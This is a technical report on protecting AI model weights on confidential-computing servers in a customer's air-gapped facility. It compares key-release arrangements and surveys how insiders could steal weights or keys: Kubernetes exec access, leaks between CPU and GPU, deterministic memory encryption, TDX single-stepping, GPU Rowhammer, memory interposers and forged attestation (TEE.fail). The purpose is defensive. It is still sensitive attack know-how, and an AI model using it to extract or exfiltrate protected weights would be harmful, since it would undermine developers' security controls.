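| Arrangement | Who could misuse the key | What a reboot costs | How access ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's own module on site | The developer's administrators, or an insider at the bank who breaks into the module or its broker | Minutes, if the module is working | The developer changes the policy on a visit, or the approval expires |
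| A module under joint control | Both parties together, or one person who gets both sets of credentials | Minutes if release is automatic, days if both parties have to attend | Either party stops further releases, if the rules let it do so alone |
| A key sealed to the server at installation | Anyone who can exploit a flaw in the approved software or firmware on that server | Minutes | There is no dependable way without access to the server |
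| Approval by courier | The developer's staff who approve requests | A round trip, possibly several days | The developer refuses the next request |

#### The developer's own module

The developer would prepare a hardware security module, a verifier and a broker at its own offices, install them in a locked case and give the bank no administrative account. The bank could then restart its server at night without calling anyone. The broker needs the same protection as the module because it handles the unwrapped data key, so it should run either inside the case or in a TEE.

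If the module breaks, the model must stay locked to pass NVIDIA's tests. The developer can install a second module as a backup, but must arrange this itself. In NVIDIA's Kubernetes design, the operator is responsible for providing an external key management system and high availability for the key-release software, neither of which is part of the standard release. NVIDIA's open-source version also leaves out the key vault, which requires a hardware-backed product.

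If the bank and the developer end up in a dispute, the developer will find it hard to end access. It can't send the module a command remotely, and the bank can refuse to let the developer's engineers in. The module would keep releasing the key until its approval expired, so the developer should set an expiry date from the start.

The bank also objects to having a locked computer on its most sensitive network that only an outside company can administer. It may accept the device only if it can prevent it from connecting to anything except the model server.

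#### Joint control

Under joint control, the module requires credentials from both the developer and the bank for certain actions. The bank's administrator could no longer register an altered image alone, and the developer couldn't secretly add software that reads the bank's data.

Approving a new image should require both parties, but either one should be able to stop key releases alone. If every policy change needed both parties, the bank could prevent the developer from withdrawing the key by not turning up. The developer also needs a way to use its credentials inside the facility, such as a visiting engineer or a signed command that the module recognizes.

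Requiring both companies to approve every key release would be more secure than requiring them to approve only policy changes. But after a power failure on a Saturday, the model would stay offline until representatives of both companies reached the building.

#### A sealed key

Here the developer is present only at installation, when its virtual machine receives the data key and encrypts it with a sealing key. The processor derives the sealing key from a secret in the chip and the measurement of the software. After a restart, the same software on the same server can obtain the same sealing key and recover the data key without a broker. Some confidential virtual machines lack a safe way to do this.

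The convenience comes from removing the later checks. No verifier looks for revoked firmware, so the revocation delay has no limit unless the software enforces one. Deleting the sealed file isn't reliable either, because the bank's administrator can back up the encrypted disk, restore it after the deletion and start the approved software again.

If the sealing key depends on the firmware version, a security update makes the sealed data key unreadable, and the developer has to return with a new one. This gives the bank a reason to postpone updates, including those that fix flaws in the protection. If the sealing key doesn't depend on the version, the bank could install older firmware with a known flaw and still unlock the weights.

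#### Approval by courier

A courier can carry the usual exchange on disk. The courier takes the virtual machine's attestation to the developer, whose verifier checks it against current revocation data, and returns with the encrypted data key. The courier could delay the reply but couldn't read the key.

This removes the need for a local revocation cache or a trusted clock. But if NVIDIA revokes the firmware just after the developer approves a request, the server could still have the key up to 92 days later, assuming a two-day return trip and a restart every 90 days.

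The virtual machine must stay on until the courier returns because its temporary private key exists only in protected memory. If the power fails before then, the reply is useless and the process starts again. With a two-day trip in each direction, a bank that restarted the server monthly would lose 48 days of service a year, about 13 percent. This process also requires the facility to let disks leave, which many secure sites may not allow.

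Such trips are plausible for very valuable models, since OpenAI sent a representative to Los Alamos with the weights. For a bank that needs its model every working day, a local module under joint control seems more practical. It would release the key automatically after a restart, under an approval that expires after a fixed period. A sealed key makes sense only if the developer is willing to lose control of the weights on that server for as long as the hardware lasts.

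### Whether offline verification only moves the trust

The failed attestation on the H200 server shows that NVIDIA's default software depends on a connection, but offline verification is possible. Checking a signature takes a public key and some arithmetic, so the verifier can do it inside the facility. Anjuna states that its verifier can check AMD reports without access to AMD's servers once staff have loaded the certificates and the revocation list. Intel says offline registration can be used in an air-gapped environment.

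There is less evidence for NVIDIA's GPUs. NVIDIA recommends Trust Outpost for air-gapped systems but gives no test results on the pages that describe it. Its validated profile for virtual machines denies general internet access and allows a local cache of verification data in place of a connection to NVIDIA. The profile's stated tests don't include a server offline long enough for that cache to expire.

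Red Hat's development tracker lists a successful test of NVIDIA's attestation, at both connected and air-gapped sites, as a goal for version 1.12 of its sandboxed containers software. The entry includes no result, and NVIDIA describes the GPU features of version 1.12 as a technology preview. A developer should therefore run its own test, including a restart after several weeks without a delivery.

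An isolated verifier cannot detect a revocation made after its last download. NVIDIA's *Attestation using NRAS (Most Secure)* recommends the cloud service as the most secure option, and current revocation data is a good reason to prefer it where a connection is available.

Another criticism is that offline verification only moves trust to whoever runs the local verifier. This is true if the bank runs both the verifier and the key broker, because its administrator could then approve an altered image. NVIDIA's design does not cover this case.

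Although the bank owns the building, the developer can give it control of only the cache and keep the clock, the verifier and the key under its own control or a third party's. An administrator who controls only the cache can withhold revocations until the stored data expires, but one who also controls the clock can withhold them indefinitely. Control of the verifier is more serious because it lets the administrator choose which software receives the key.

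Even then, the developer depends on more than it would at a connected site, where it could keep the verifier and the key in its own guarded building. In the air-gapped facility, they sit in a case in the bank's server room, and their safety depends on whether the bank's staff can open the case without destroying the key or leaving traces. An independent custodian, such as an auditing firm, could inspect the case and supervise access to it, but the bank would have to let the firm's employees in and the developer would have to trust them.

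## What administrators can still do through software and firmware

An administrator at the bank can do a lot through software and firmware without opening the server or the developer's locked case. They don't have to extract all 400 gigabytes of weights, because the encrypted file is already on the bank's disk and anyone with the 32-byte data key can decrypt a copy on another computer. A leak of one bit per second would reveal the key in just over four minutes, whereas the weights would take about 100,000 years.

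### Entering the virtual machine through Kubernetes

The most direct route is through Kubernetes, which many companies use to run their models, and it requires no flaw in any chip. Kubernetes administrators can start a command inside a running program's environment, normally to find out why something has failed. *EnclaveX* points out that this also works when the environment is a confidential virtual machine. The administrator gets what amounts to root access and can read sensitive data there.

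Neither memory encryption nor attestation stops such requests if the approved image accepts them, just as neither stops someone from using a login account left in the image. A developer who has removed SSH and every login account may still have left this route open, because Kubernetes needs some way to start and stop programs in the virtual machine.

The weakness comes from protecting a whole virtual machine. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) notes that a user of Intel TDX must trust the virtual machine's entire operating system and services. Intel's older SGX protected a single program with a much smaller supporting library. *Implement Kubernetes Pod-Level Remote Attestation for Confidential Workloads on dstack* (2026) adds that Kubernetes constantly schedules, scales and moves programs, and that existing products do not fully solve how to attest them.

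*EnclaveX* narrows the protection to the program that serves the model:

1. The CPU measures the virtual machine's kernel at start-up, including an added module that can attest other programs.
2. An attestation service, itself in a TEE, checks the reports from the virtual machine and the GPU, then gives the module a signing key.
3. The module hashes the model's program when it runs and signs the result.
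4. The service compares the hash with the developer's policy and gives the decryption key to that program only.

The kernel also blocks memory dumps, so an administrator inside the virtual machine can't copy the key out of the program's memory. The extra attestation added about 0.015 seconds to the 1.16 seconds for attesting the virtual machine and GPU.

The evidence that this design keeps an administrator out is weaker than the evidence that it is fast. The experiments measured speed, and none had an administrator try to steal a key. The prototype also ran on pre-production Intel hardware, so the team skipped one signature check, and its verifier ignored unrecognized GPU measurements. A root user may have other ways to access a program's memory, such as loading their own kernel module, and the developer would have to block those too.

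A simpler remedy is to make the software inside the virtual machine reject commands from Kubernetes administrators. This rule has to be part of the measured image, or an administrator could edit it. If there is only one model on one server, the developer could also do without Kubernetes. Either choice makes faults harder to diagnose, because the bank's staff could no longer look inside the virtual machine when the model stops responding.

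### Six paths between the CPU and the GPU

An administrator outside the virtual machine can still watch its traffic with the GPU. Gu and colleagues identified six paths for this traffic on an H100, all using memory that the host can access, and examined each for information that the host could read or change.

| Path | What the host can see or change | Remedy that Gu and colleagues suggest |
|---|---|---|
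| Commands between the driver and the GSP | Message headers and queue positions | Encrypt the headers and queue data |
| Small memory transfers through the GSP | Timing that separates large transfers from small ones | Make every request take the same time, or add random delays |
| Reports of memory faults | A pointer that moves when a new fault arrives | None, as they consider the risk low |
| Unified memory, which moves data between CPU and GPU as needed | Queue data and completion signals of the set-up channel | Encrypt these fields |
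| Erasure of freed memory | The erase commands and the signals that report completion | Protect the channel more strongly |
| CUDA, which carries the weights | Unknown | None, as the code is closed |

Gu and colleagues don't report recovering weights through any of these paths. They found that NVIDIA had left some information around the encrypted data unprotected. They disclosed all their findings to NVIDIA but don't report a fix.

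#### Headers in plaintext

The driver sends commands to the GSP through a queue in shared memory. It encrypts the contents of each command but not the header, which contains a sequence number and the number of queue slots the command fills. Gu and colleagues decoded 1,588 types of command from NVIDIA's software. They found that the slot count often identifies the type of a command that fills more than one slot, because few commands are that long.

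The host can find these headers quickly because a table in shared memory lists the addresses of the queues and all their slots. The table is easy to recognize because its first entry is its own address.

This lets an administrator follow which operations the driver requests from the GPU, though not the details. They could also change the queue positions so that the GSP skips, repeats or reorders commands. Gu and colleagues describe this as a possible partial loss of integrity and report no working attack. The administrator can't write their own commands because they don't have the session key.

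The GSP has to read a message's header before it can decrypt the message, and the administrator can put anything in that header. This would be more dangerous if the firmware that reads headers had a bug, because a malformed header might then corrupt the GSP's memory, which is behind the barrier that protects the weights. Gu and colleagues report no such bug, but few outsiders can look for one because the code is closed.

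#### Timing that reveals size

Gu and colleagues also timed 4,394 small transfers between the virtual machine and the GSP, from the virtual machine's start to its shutdown. Transfers of 8 to 256 bytes all took about the same time, because making the request took longer than moving the data. Transfers of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer. An observer could therefore distinguish a 4,096-byte transfer from these smaller ones without decrypting either.

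This reveals very little about the weights. Even if all 4,394 transfers had been the largest size, they would have carried only 18 megabytes, so a 400-gigabyte model must be transferred another way. The administrator can already see the size of the encrypted file on the disk. Timing could be more useful in helping the administrator guess the structure of a secret model or how heavily the bank's clients are using it.

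#### False completion signals

The driver signs its commands to erase freed memory, but the signals that SEC2 sends back when it has erased the memory are unprotected. SEC2 can decrypt data but can't encrypt it, and Gu and colleagues found no key for messages in that direction. They ask NVIDIA to explain why the signals are unprotected.

An administrator who forged a signal might make the driver reuse a piece of memory before SEC2 had erased it, and another program could then find old weights there. On the bank's server, that program would also be in the developer's virtual machine, and the GPU's firewall would still keep the host out. The forgery would therefore help a thief only if they already controlled a program inside that virtual machine.

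The set-up channel for unified memory has a similar gap. An administrator could redirect its queue to commands they had prepared, but SEC2 should reject them because they lack a valid signature.

#### The path that carries the weights

Gu and colleagues could not determine whether the CUDA path protects confidentiality or integrity. Asad and Grunseid's count of decryption calls on a B200 suggests that the bulk data is encrypted, but it doesn't show whether CUDA leaves headers or signals exposed, as the open-source drivers do. NVIDIA could resolve this by publishing the relevant code or letting an independent team review it.

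### What ciphertext in CPU memory gives away

Memory encryption on current server CPUs is deterministic, so the same value at the same address always gives the same ciphertext under the same key. The encryption of traffic to the GPU avoids this by using a new initialization vector each time. Memory encryption doesn't, because a new vector for every write would take up extra memory and slow down every access.

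Suppose a program works through a secret seven-bit key and writes each bit to the same memory location in turn. At that address, the CPU encrypts 1 as Q and 0 as K. The administrator can't decrypt either letter, but reads the location after every write and sees this:

Q K K Q Q K Q

The key must be 1001101 if Q means 1, or 0110010 if Q means 0. The administrator has reduced 128 possible keys to two without breaking the encryption, and can try both. Real CPUs encrypt blocks of 16 bytes, so the pattern is this clear only when the rest of the block stays the same.

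*HyperTheft* (2024) applied this idea to AI models, recovering neural network weights by watching how the ciphertext changed while the networks ran in protected CPU memory. The recovered weights were meant to behave like the originals rather than match them exactly, which is enough for someone who wants to use the model.

AMD counters this attack with ciphertext hiding, a feature of its newer server processors. When the hypervisor reads a protected virtual machine's memory, it gets a fixed value instead of the ciphertext, so it cannot see the ciphertext change. Intel TDX also returns a fixed value to the hypervisor, so the bank's Intel server should block the software-based form of this attack. A memory interposer can still record the ciphertext.

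*HyperTheft* is also less relevant when GPUs run the model. The attack depends on observing intermediate results as they change, and on the bank's server those results are in GPU memory. The CPU handles the weights only while loading them, but it also handles the data key and the session keys. Programs that use keys are the classic target of attacks that observe ciphertext.

### Attacks on the confidential virtual machine

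Gu and colleagues warn that any compromise of the confidential virtual machine also undermines the GPU's protection, because the virtual machine holds the data before it goes to the GPU and has full control over the GPU's configuration. They cite eight studies of weaknesses in AMD SEV-SNP and four of weaknesses in Intel TDX, published between 2022 and 2026. A developer most needs to ask about the latest attacks on each.

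#### AMD SEV-SNP

SEV-SNP keeps a table that records which virtual machine owns each page of memory, and the CPU checks it before letting the hypervisor write to a page. *RMPocalypse* (Schlüter and Shinde, 2025) showed that a host can alter this table while the processor is still setting it up, because the table can't yet protect itself. The host can then undo the protection of virtual machines that start later. AMD responded with a firmware update.

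*Heracles* (2025), by Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, describes a chosen-plaintext attack. The attacker gets the processor to encrypt chosen values, then compares the results with the ciphertext of a secret. A match reveals the secret. The host can trigger this encryption by moving the virtual machine's pages in memory, because the CPU re-encrypts them for their new addresses. Ciphertext hiding prevents the comparison by stopping the host from reading the ciphertext. On processors without it, the developer can require a launch setting that forbids the host from moving pages.

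#### Intel TDX

The attacks on TDX are more relevant to the bank's server. The host decides when a virtual machine runs and can interrupt it. If the host manages to interrupt it after every instruction, which researchers call single-stepping, the host can follow the program's progress in detail. This can reveal parts of a cryptographic key, because some cryptographic code runs different instructions for a 1 in the key than for a 0.

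Wilke, Sieck and Eisenbarth demonstrated single-stepping against TDX in *TDXdown* (2024). In *TDXploit* (2025), Rauscher, Wilke and colleagues presented new single-stepping techniques and combined them with attacks on the CPU's cache, its small, fast internal memory. *TELESCOPE* (2026), by Rauscher, Weissteiner and Gruss, uses a neighbouring core's performance counters, which keep running totals of processor events, to leak data that TDX is meant to protect.

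Single-stepping returned within a year, which suggests that developers shouldn't expect one update to end this type of attack. Gu and colleagues say that flaws in confidential virtual machines require timely updates to firmware and to microcode, the replaceable instructions inside a CPU. At the bank, the host's staff install these updates. The developer can require them through the minimum versions in its release policy, but must first find out from Intel which version blocks each attack.

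#### What these attacks could get

Single-stepping through the decryption of 400 gigabytes would be extremely slow, so a thief would target the keys. The virtual machine unwraps the data key each time it starts, and the administrator can restart it repeatedly to collect more observations. A developer can limit this by capping key releases per week. A bank that reaches the cap after a series of real power failures would have to ask for more.

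Erasing the data key after loading the model also helps, but the virtual machine must keep its session keys to send prompts to the GPU and read the answers. An administrator can record all the ciphertext that passes through the staging buffer while the model loads. If an attack a month later extracts the session key that encrypted this traffic, the administrator may be able to decrypt the recording and obtain the weights.

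Replacing the session keys after loading would prevent this if the software also destroyed the old ones. But as of August 2025, Blackwell GPUs couldn't replace the keys without a restart, after which the weights have to cross the link again.

None of the published attacks that Gu and colleagues discuss follows this path from a flaw in TDX to the weights in a Blackwell GPU. But each step is plausible for an attacker who controls the host, and the attacker could make the recording before anyone had found a suitable flaw.

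### Changing the firmware

Confidential mode also has to protect against an insider who tampers with the GPU's firmware. Secure boot stops this person from installing their own firmware, but it may not stop them from installing an older version that NVIDIA signed. The developer can set a policy that rejects old versions and withholds the data key.

That check helps only before the broker releases the key. An administrator could wait until the weights are in the GPU, then install older signed firmware and reset the GPU. The older firmware would then have to erase the memory before the host could reach it. If its erasing step had a flaw, the weights might survive the reset, and a failed attestation afterwards would come too late to protect them.

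This case is hypothetical, and Gu and colleagues report no such flaw. NVIDIA says that confidential mode covers rollback attacks, but a developer should ask whether the GPU refuses to start old firmware or starts it and reports the version. Refusing protects weights already in the GPU's memory, while reporting only lets the developer withhold the key the next time it would be released.

Similar questions apply to the management controller, because Gu and colleagues did not test NVIDIA's claim that confidential mode blocks the controller's access to the customer's data. An administrator in another city can use the controller to reset the server or install firmware, so the firmware insider doesn't need to enter the server room. The developer should therefore treat this person's access as remote when deciding whom the bank has to screen.

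#### Dependence on NVIDIA

Closed code like NVIDIA's is common. Only 12 of the 51 designs that Wang and colleagues surveyed had released their source code, and most of the 51 required users to trust a substantial amount of code. NVIDIA's design is unusual mainly because so many companies depend on it.

Outside reviewers can still examine closed code. Gu and colleagues cite Google's security reviews of AMD's security processor in 2022 and Intel TDX in 2023, but no equivalent review of NVIDIA's GPU firmware. A developer large enough to negotiate with NVIDIA could ask for one, or for permission to have its own team review the firmware.

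A thief with NVIDIA's key for signing firmware could get malicious firmware to run on the GPU, but if the GPU measured it correctly, attestation would fail because the firmware's hash wouldn't match any of NVIDIA's reference values. The thief would probably also need the key that signs the reference values, or a way to make the GPU report a false measurement. NVIDIA can make it harder to steal both keys by keeping them in separate places under separate staff.

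### Flipping bits in GPU memory

NVIDIA's security notice of 21 August 2026 concerned a different type of attack, called Rowhammer. Memory chips store each bit as an electric charge in a cell, with the cells arranged in closely packed rows. Reading one row repeatedly can drain charge from neighbouring rows until some of their bits change. An attacker can therefore change bits in someone else's row with permission to read only their own.

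*GPUHammer* (2025) was the first paper to demonstrate Rowhammer bit flips on a GPU. The flips could make a model's answers less accurate, but they didn't reveal its weights.

*GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) went further by targeting page tables, the lists the GPU uses to determine which parts of memory each program may use. The attack places one of these tables in a vulnerable spot in memory and flips a bit in it. The altered entry then points to another page table, which lets the attacker's program rewrite its own permissions and then read and change all of the GPU's memory. Lin and colleagues used this to copy a language model's weights from another program. They also gained root access to the host computer, even with the IOMMU, the hardware that limits which CPU memory a device can reach, switched on.

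The attack was run on an RTX A6000, a workstation card with GDDR6 memory, while error correction was switched off. Error correction, which NVIDIA recommended as the main defence, stores extra bits that let the card repair a single flipped bit and detect two.

*GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) then defeated that defence. Earlier attacks directed much of their hammering at decoy rows, which divert the memory chip's built-in protection against Rowhammer. *GPUThor* hammers the rows next to its target 6.6 times as intensively as they did. With error correction off, it produced between about 72,000 and 377,000 bit flips per gigabyte on four types of card, up to 500 times as many as the best earlier attack on a GPU.

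With so many flips, some fall too close together for error correction to repair. On the four cards, Lin and colleagues found 387 pairs of flips that error correction would detect but couldn't repair, and two groups of three that it would miss or repair wrongly. Even a detected error can be useful to an attacker, because the card takes about 10 milliseconds to stop the program, which is long enough for the program to use the corrupted data.

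Lin and colleagues gained a root account with error correction enabled on the A6000, the only card they tested with that setting. They rented the other three cards from a cloud provider that didn't offer it. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* overstates the result by reporting that the attack gained a root account on all four cards with error correction enabled.

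#### Why the bank's server is less exposed

All of these attacks start with a program running on the GPU. An administrator outside the developer's virtual machine can't run one on a GPU in confidential mode, because the GPU accepts work only from that virtual machine. An administrator who can run programs inside it may already have easier ways to reach the weights.

The B200 also uses a different type of memory, HBM (high-bandwidth memory), which is stacked beside the processor in the same package. According to The Next Web, NVIDIA saw no bit flips on HBM2e cards under the same attack patterns, and the researchers found none on HBM or on GDDR7, the successor to GDDR6.

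Memory may be vulnerable to Rowhammer even if an attack on it has failed. TecnoAndroid's *GPUThor, l’attacco che aggira l’ECC delle GPU NVIDIA*, an Italian news report, says that the researchers consider newer HBM3 and GDDR7 cards potentially vulnerable if someone can flip several bits at once, and that a repair feature on Blackwell slows the attack without blocking it. Lin and colleagues note in *GPUBreach* that an earlier NVIDIA notice listed Hopper and Blackwell among the generations that Rowhammer might affect.

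No software patch removes the weakness. NVIDIA advises customers to use error correction together with the IOMMU, monitor error counts and restrict programs they don't trust. The Next Web reports that the researchers want stronger error correction or better defences built into future memory. They planned to publish the attack code on 15 November 2026, which would let others try it on more types of card.

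If the bank is allowed to run GPU programs inside the developer's virtual machine, perhaps to adapt the model to its records, an ordinary account there might be enough to attempt a Rowhammer attack. The developer can avoid this by accepting only data from the bank and running all the GPU code itself, or by giving the bank's programs a separate GPU outside the virtual machine that holds the weights.

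## What staff with physical access to the servers can do

A developer can block most software attacks by removing logins, requiring current firmware and keeping the bank's programs off the GPUs. These measures don't protect the memory modules, which sit in slots beside the CPU, where an employee with a badge can reach them. TEE.fail, an attack published in October 2025, starts at these modules and gets past NVIDIA's checks without breaking into a GPU.

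### How TEE.fail defeats Intel's attestation

TEE.fail uses a memory interposer to record encrypted traffic and exploits the deterministic encryption. Intel describes the method as building a dictionary that matches ciphertexts to the values they encrypt. The method works on data with few possible values, which can include intermediate results of a calculation with a secret key.

Chuang and colleagues were the first to do this with DDR5, the type of memory in current servers. They bought their equipment secondhand and write that hobbyists could repeat the attack for under $1,000. They trace the earlier estimate of $170,000 to *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2019). Lee and colleagues recorded memory addresses instead of data. The CPU they attacked didn't encrypt the addresses, and from the order in which programs used their memory, they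 recovered confidential data from a spelling checker and a database cache. Both attacks require someone to record the memory bus, which has become cheap to do.

The team tested servers with Intel's fifth-generation Xeon processors and with AMD's Zen 5 processors, which have the newest version of SEV-SNP. They extracted a provisioning key from the Intel server. Intel certifies this key, which is then used to certify the attestation key that signs reports on virtual machines. Both TDX and the older SGX depend on the provisioning key. The server had Intel's "UpToDate" status, so an ordinary verifier would have trusted it fully.

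With the provisioning key, Chuang and colleagues could create attestation keys and sign any report. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an employee of the blockchain company Ritual, one forged report contained nonsensical measurements and still passed at Intel's highest trust level. A forged report can also come from a machine other than the server whose key was extracted. Goodin (2025) writes in *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* that even a computer with a non-Intel CPU could present one.

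The attacker also needs control of the host's operating system, which the bank's administrator already has. Goodin writes that the attack takes three minutes, while the Ritual essay gives about 15 minutes. One version of the device fits in a 17-inch briefcase. The attacker can remove the device after getting the key, so someone who inspected the bank's server the next day might find nothing unusual.

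### A GPU report from another computer

According to Goodin, an NVIDIA GPU's attestation report isn't tied to a particular virtual machine. A genuine report from a GPU in one computer can therefore support a false claim about another. Chuang and colleagues exploited this gap without extracting any key from an NVIDIA GPU.

The researchers tried this on dstack, software from Phala Network for running applications in TDX virtual machines. Two applications, a programming notebook and a front end for a language model, passed NVIDIA's attestation while running without protection. The researchers noted that they didn't need to own a GPU, because they could borrow an attestation report from someone else's.

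A nonce doesn't prevent this, because it only proves that the report is new, and the borrowed GPU is switched on and can sign a new report whenever the verifier requests one. At the bank, the borrowed GPU could even be one of the eight that the developer has registered. The administrator could leave that GPU in confidential mode to respond to the verifier, and run the model on unprotected GPUs elsewhere.

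NVIDIA told Goodin that this kind of attack is less of a risk to GPUs at sites with both physical security and protections like Intel TDX. The mention of TDX is not very reassuring, since the researchers had learned to forge TDX attestations. Goodin also found NVIDIA claiming elsewhere that its technology protects against "anyone with physical access to the servers".

Several groups have since tried to link the two reports. The network in *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* includes the GPU's report in the data that the CPU signs. This makes it harder to substitute another GPU as long as the CPU's report is genuine. But someone with a stolen provisioning key can sign a forged CPU report that contains a borrowed GPU report.

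*TDX+C-GPU EAR profile* (Kostal, 2026), a draft internet standard, sets out a format for checking a TDX virtual machine and its NVIDIA GPUs in Microsoft's Azure cloud as one unit. It is meant to prevent this kind of substitution before a broker releases a key. Neither proposal establishes that NVIDIA has changed the GPU's own report, so a developer should ask NVIDIA whether the GPU now signs anything that identifies the virtual machine using it.

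A forged CPU report would expose the weights even if the link between the CPU and GPU were perfect, because the virtual machine decrypts the weights before sending them to any GPU. If the supposed virtual machine is really an ordinary program on the administrator's computer, the administrator has the data key before the weights reach a GPU.

### Three related attacks

Researchers published three other attacks on protected memory at about the same time. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), an introduction to AMD's technology, lists BadRAM among the threats. BadRAM uses aliasing, in which two addresses lead to the same place in memory. The CPU may guard one address while the host uses the other.

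A start-up check can look for such duplicates. Battering RAM gets around that check with a cheap interposer, as *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) explains. WireTap is the forerunner of TEE.fail.

| Attack | Memory type | Published cost | Traffic read or altered | Result | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadRAM | | | Altered, by aliasing | AMD SEV-SNP affected | Check for aliases at start-up |
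| Battering RAM | DDR4 | Low | Altered, in a way that the start-up check misses | Decrypted data from an AMD TEE | None in the chip makers' default protections |
| WireTap | DDR4 | Under $1,000 | Read | Signing key for forged SGX reports in under 45 minutes | None in hardware; some networks now admit only approved machines |
| TEE.fail | DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Read | Intel provisioning key, and signing keys from an AMD virtual machine | None for current processors |

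Intel says that WireTap and Battering RAM were specific to its third-generation Xeon servers with DDR4 memory. The bank's server needs a newer processor to run TDX, so neither published attack works on it. This offers limited reassurance, because TEE.fail extended WireTap to DDR5 only four weeks after WireTap came out. A DDR5 version of Battering RAM could be worse for the developer, since the attacker might decrypt protected memory directly instead of inferring a key from patterns.

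### Getting the data key with a forged report

None of these experiments involved an AI developer's weights. To get them, the bank's administrator would have to combine the demonstrated attacks with some further steps. The bank's disk already holds two things the administrator would need, the encrypted weights and the developer's virtual machine image. The administrator can use the image to work out the measurements that the verifier checks for.

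A forged attestation report could contain an approved image's measurements, the verifier's nonce and the administrator's public key. The broker would then accept the report as proof that the approved image was running on an approved server, and encrypt the data key with that public key, which would let the administrator decrypt it.

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Recover the provisioning key from a fully updated Intel server | Demonstrated in TEE.fail |
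| Get a forged TDX report past Intel's verification | Demonstrated in TEE.fail |
| Use another computer's GPU report to pass NVIDIA's check | Demonstrated in TEE.fail on two applications |
| Get a service to send its master secret in reply to a forged report | Demonstrated in WireTap, with an SGX report on a test network |
| Get a developer's key broker to send the data key for AI weights | Inferred |
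| Decrypt the weights and run them on another computer | Inferred |

The closest demonstration of an attack on a key broker is WireTap, which used a forged attestation report to join the test network of Secret Network, a blockchain that uses SGX to keep its data private. The network accepted the report and sent back its "consensus seed", the secret on which the privacy of the whole network depends. A developer's key broker also uses an attestation report to decide whether to release a secret, so the attack would probably work on a broker that relies on attestation alone.

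A broker that has other information is harder to deceive. It might accept requests only over a cable that runs directly from the server into the developer's locked case. It could also compare its log with the server's restarts, because a theft might leave one more release than there were restarts. An administrator could avoid this by sending the forged request in place of the genuine one during a real restart.

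The bank could also extract the provisioning key before the developer has delivered anything, when probably nobody is watching. A developer that starts guarding the server only when it installs the weights may therefore be too late.

### Taking the key from memory during loading

An administrator could instead attack the developer's genuine virtual machine while it loads the model, without tampering with the attestation. Chuang and colleagues showed that this can work even if the provisioning key is safe. They recorded the memory of a Secret Network machine, recovered a private key from the protected program itself, and used it to obtain the network's master key. On the AMD server, they recovered signing keys from OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, inside a confidential virtual machine. AMD's ciphertext hiding didn't prevent this because it only stops the hypervisor from reading the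 ciphertext.

OpenSSL's code was "constant-time", meaning it was written so that its timing and pattern of memory use do not depend on the secret. This standard precaution against side channels doesn't hide the values that the program writes to memory, and deterministic encryption reveals when those values repeat.

The developer's virtual machine uses its own private key to recover the data key from the broker's encrypted reply. If that operation leaks in the same way, an administrator who has saved the reply can decrypt it. This step is an inference, and whether it works depends on the key type and the library the developer has chosen.

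The weights are a poor target for this method. The CPU encrypts memory in 16-byte blocks, so at one byte per weight each block holds 16 weights. A block can have 2¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10³⁸, values, and no dictionary could cover more than a tiny fraction of them. An administrator might recognize blocks that contain only zeros, but not the numbers that make the model useful. An attack like Battering RAM would put the weights in more danger if someone made it work on the bank's server.

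The few seconds in which the virtual machine handles keys therefore matter more to the developer than the minutes in which it moves the weights. In an air-gapped facility, a key broker that runs in a TEE on one of the bank's ordinary servers keeps its keys in the same kind of memory. A locked case with its own security module is a better place for the broker, provided that the bank's staff can't open the case unnoticed.

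### Attacking the GPU package

A B200's memory is in the same package as its processor, so there is no slot for an interposer. That memory probably holds the weights in plaintext, and someone who could tap the connections inside the package might read them without a key.

Gu and colleagues leave such attacks out of their threat model. They judge that the package's many layers, dense connections and protective coatings make the attacks difficult, but they did not test this.

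Other features of the bank's server make this attack harder still. GPU memory loses its contents without power, so the thief would have to probe a chip while it was running. The model is also spread over at least three GPUs, so one successful attempt would yield only part of the weights. With every failure, the bank would lose an expensive GPU, and the developer could ask about the missing serial number. A rational thief would first try a cheap attack on the CPU's memory, which can expose the same weights.

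The argument about packaging doesn't cover the RTX PRO 6000, the card in NVIDIA's validated setup for self-hosted models, because its memory chips are outside the GPU package. NVIDIA encrypts the traffic to those chips. But after TEE.fail, a developer would also need to know whether the same value always produces the same ciphertext and whether the card detects altered data.

#### Making the chip skip a check

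An attacker can also try fault injection, which means disturbing a chip's power supply or clock at a critical moment so that the processor makes a mistake, such as skipping a signature check. On a GPU, the obvious target would be the Foundation Security Processor, which checks the firmware that everything else depends on. If the processor skipped that check, malicious firmware might start and read the protected memory. The malicious firmware might also report false measurements, because firmware helps produce the attestation.

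Voltage fault injection has some precedent on CPUs. *AMD SEV-SNP* cites a notice about its use against AMD's protected virtual machines. NVIDIA's security processors may not have the same weakness, since chips differ in how well they detect disturbances. A developer with a very valuable model could ask for results from an independent laboratory that has tried the attack on the exact GPU.

*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* suggests that attackers may not need such methods. It describes a software-only attack on AMD's EPYC Milan processors that extracted the root seed, the secret from which the processor derives its attestation keys. The attackers first ran their own code on AMD's security processor, then exploited a flaw in the hardware that controls access to the chip's permanent secrets. Someone with a stolen seed can make an outdated machine appear up to date. The bank's Intel server doesn't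 have this flaw, but the result is a warning about relying on any secret in a chip that the host owns.

Some researchers want to build processors that resist tampering by their owners. According to the Ritual essay, one project is developing a chip that never stores its keys and instead regenerates them from tiny random variations in its silicon, which probing tends to destroy. That project alone should take four years, so it can't help a developer who has a customer waiting now.

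### Stronger memory encryption

The attacks in the table need different defenses. An attacker who alters or redirects traffic, as in Battering RAM, should fail if the CPU can detect changes (integrity) and recognize old data that has been put back (freshness). TEE.fail only records traffic, so checking for tampering would not detect it. Preventing it requires encryption that produces a different ciphertext each time it encrypts the same data.

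Early versions of Intel's SGX for personal computers encrypted memory so that repeated values looked different, and they also protected against replay. But they covered only 256 megabytes of memory according to Goodin, or 512 according to Chuang and colleagues, while servers need as much as a terabyte. An Intel spokesman told Goodin that adding full confidentiality, integrity and replay protection would significantly raise the total cost of ownership, and that the company was still looking for a better balance.

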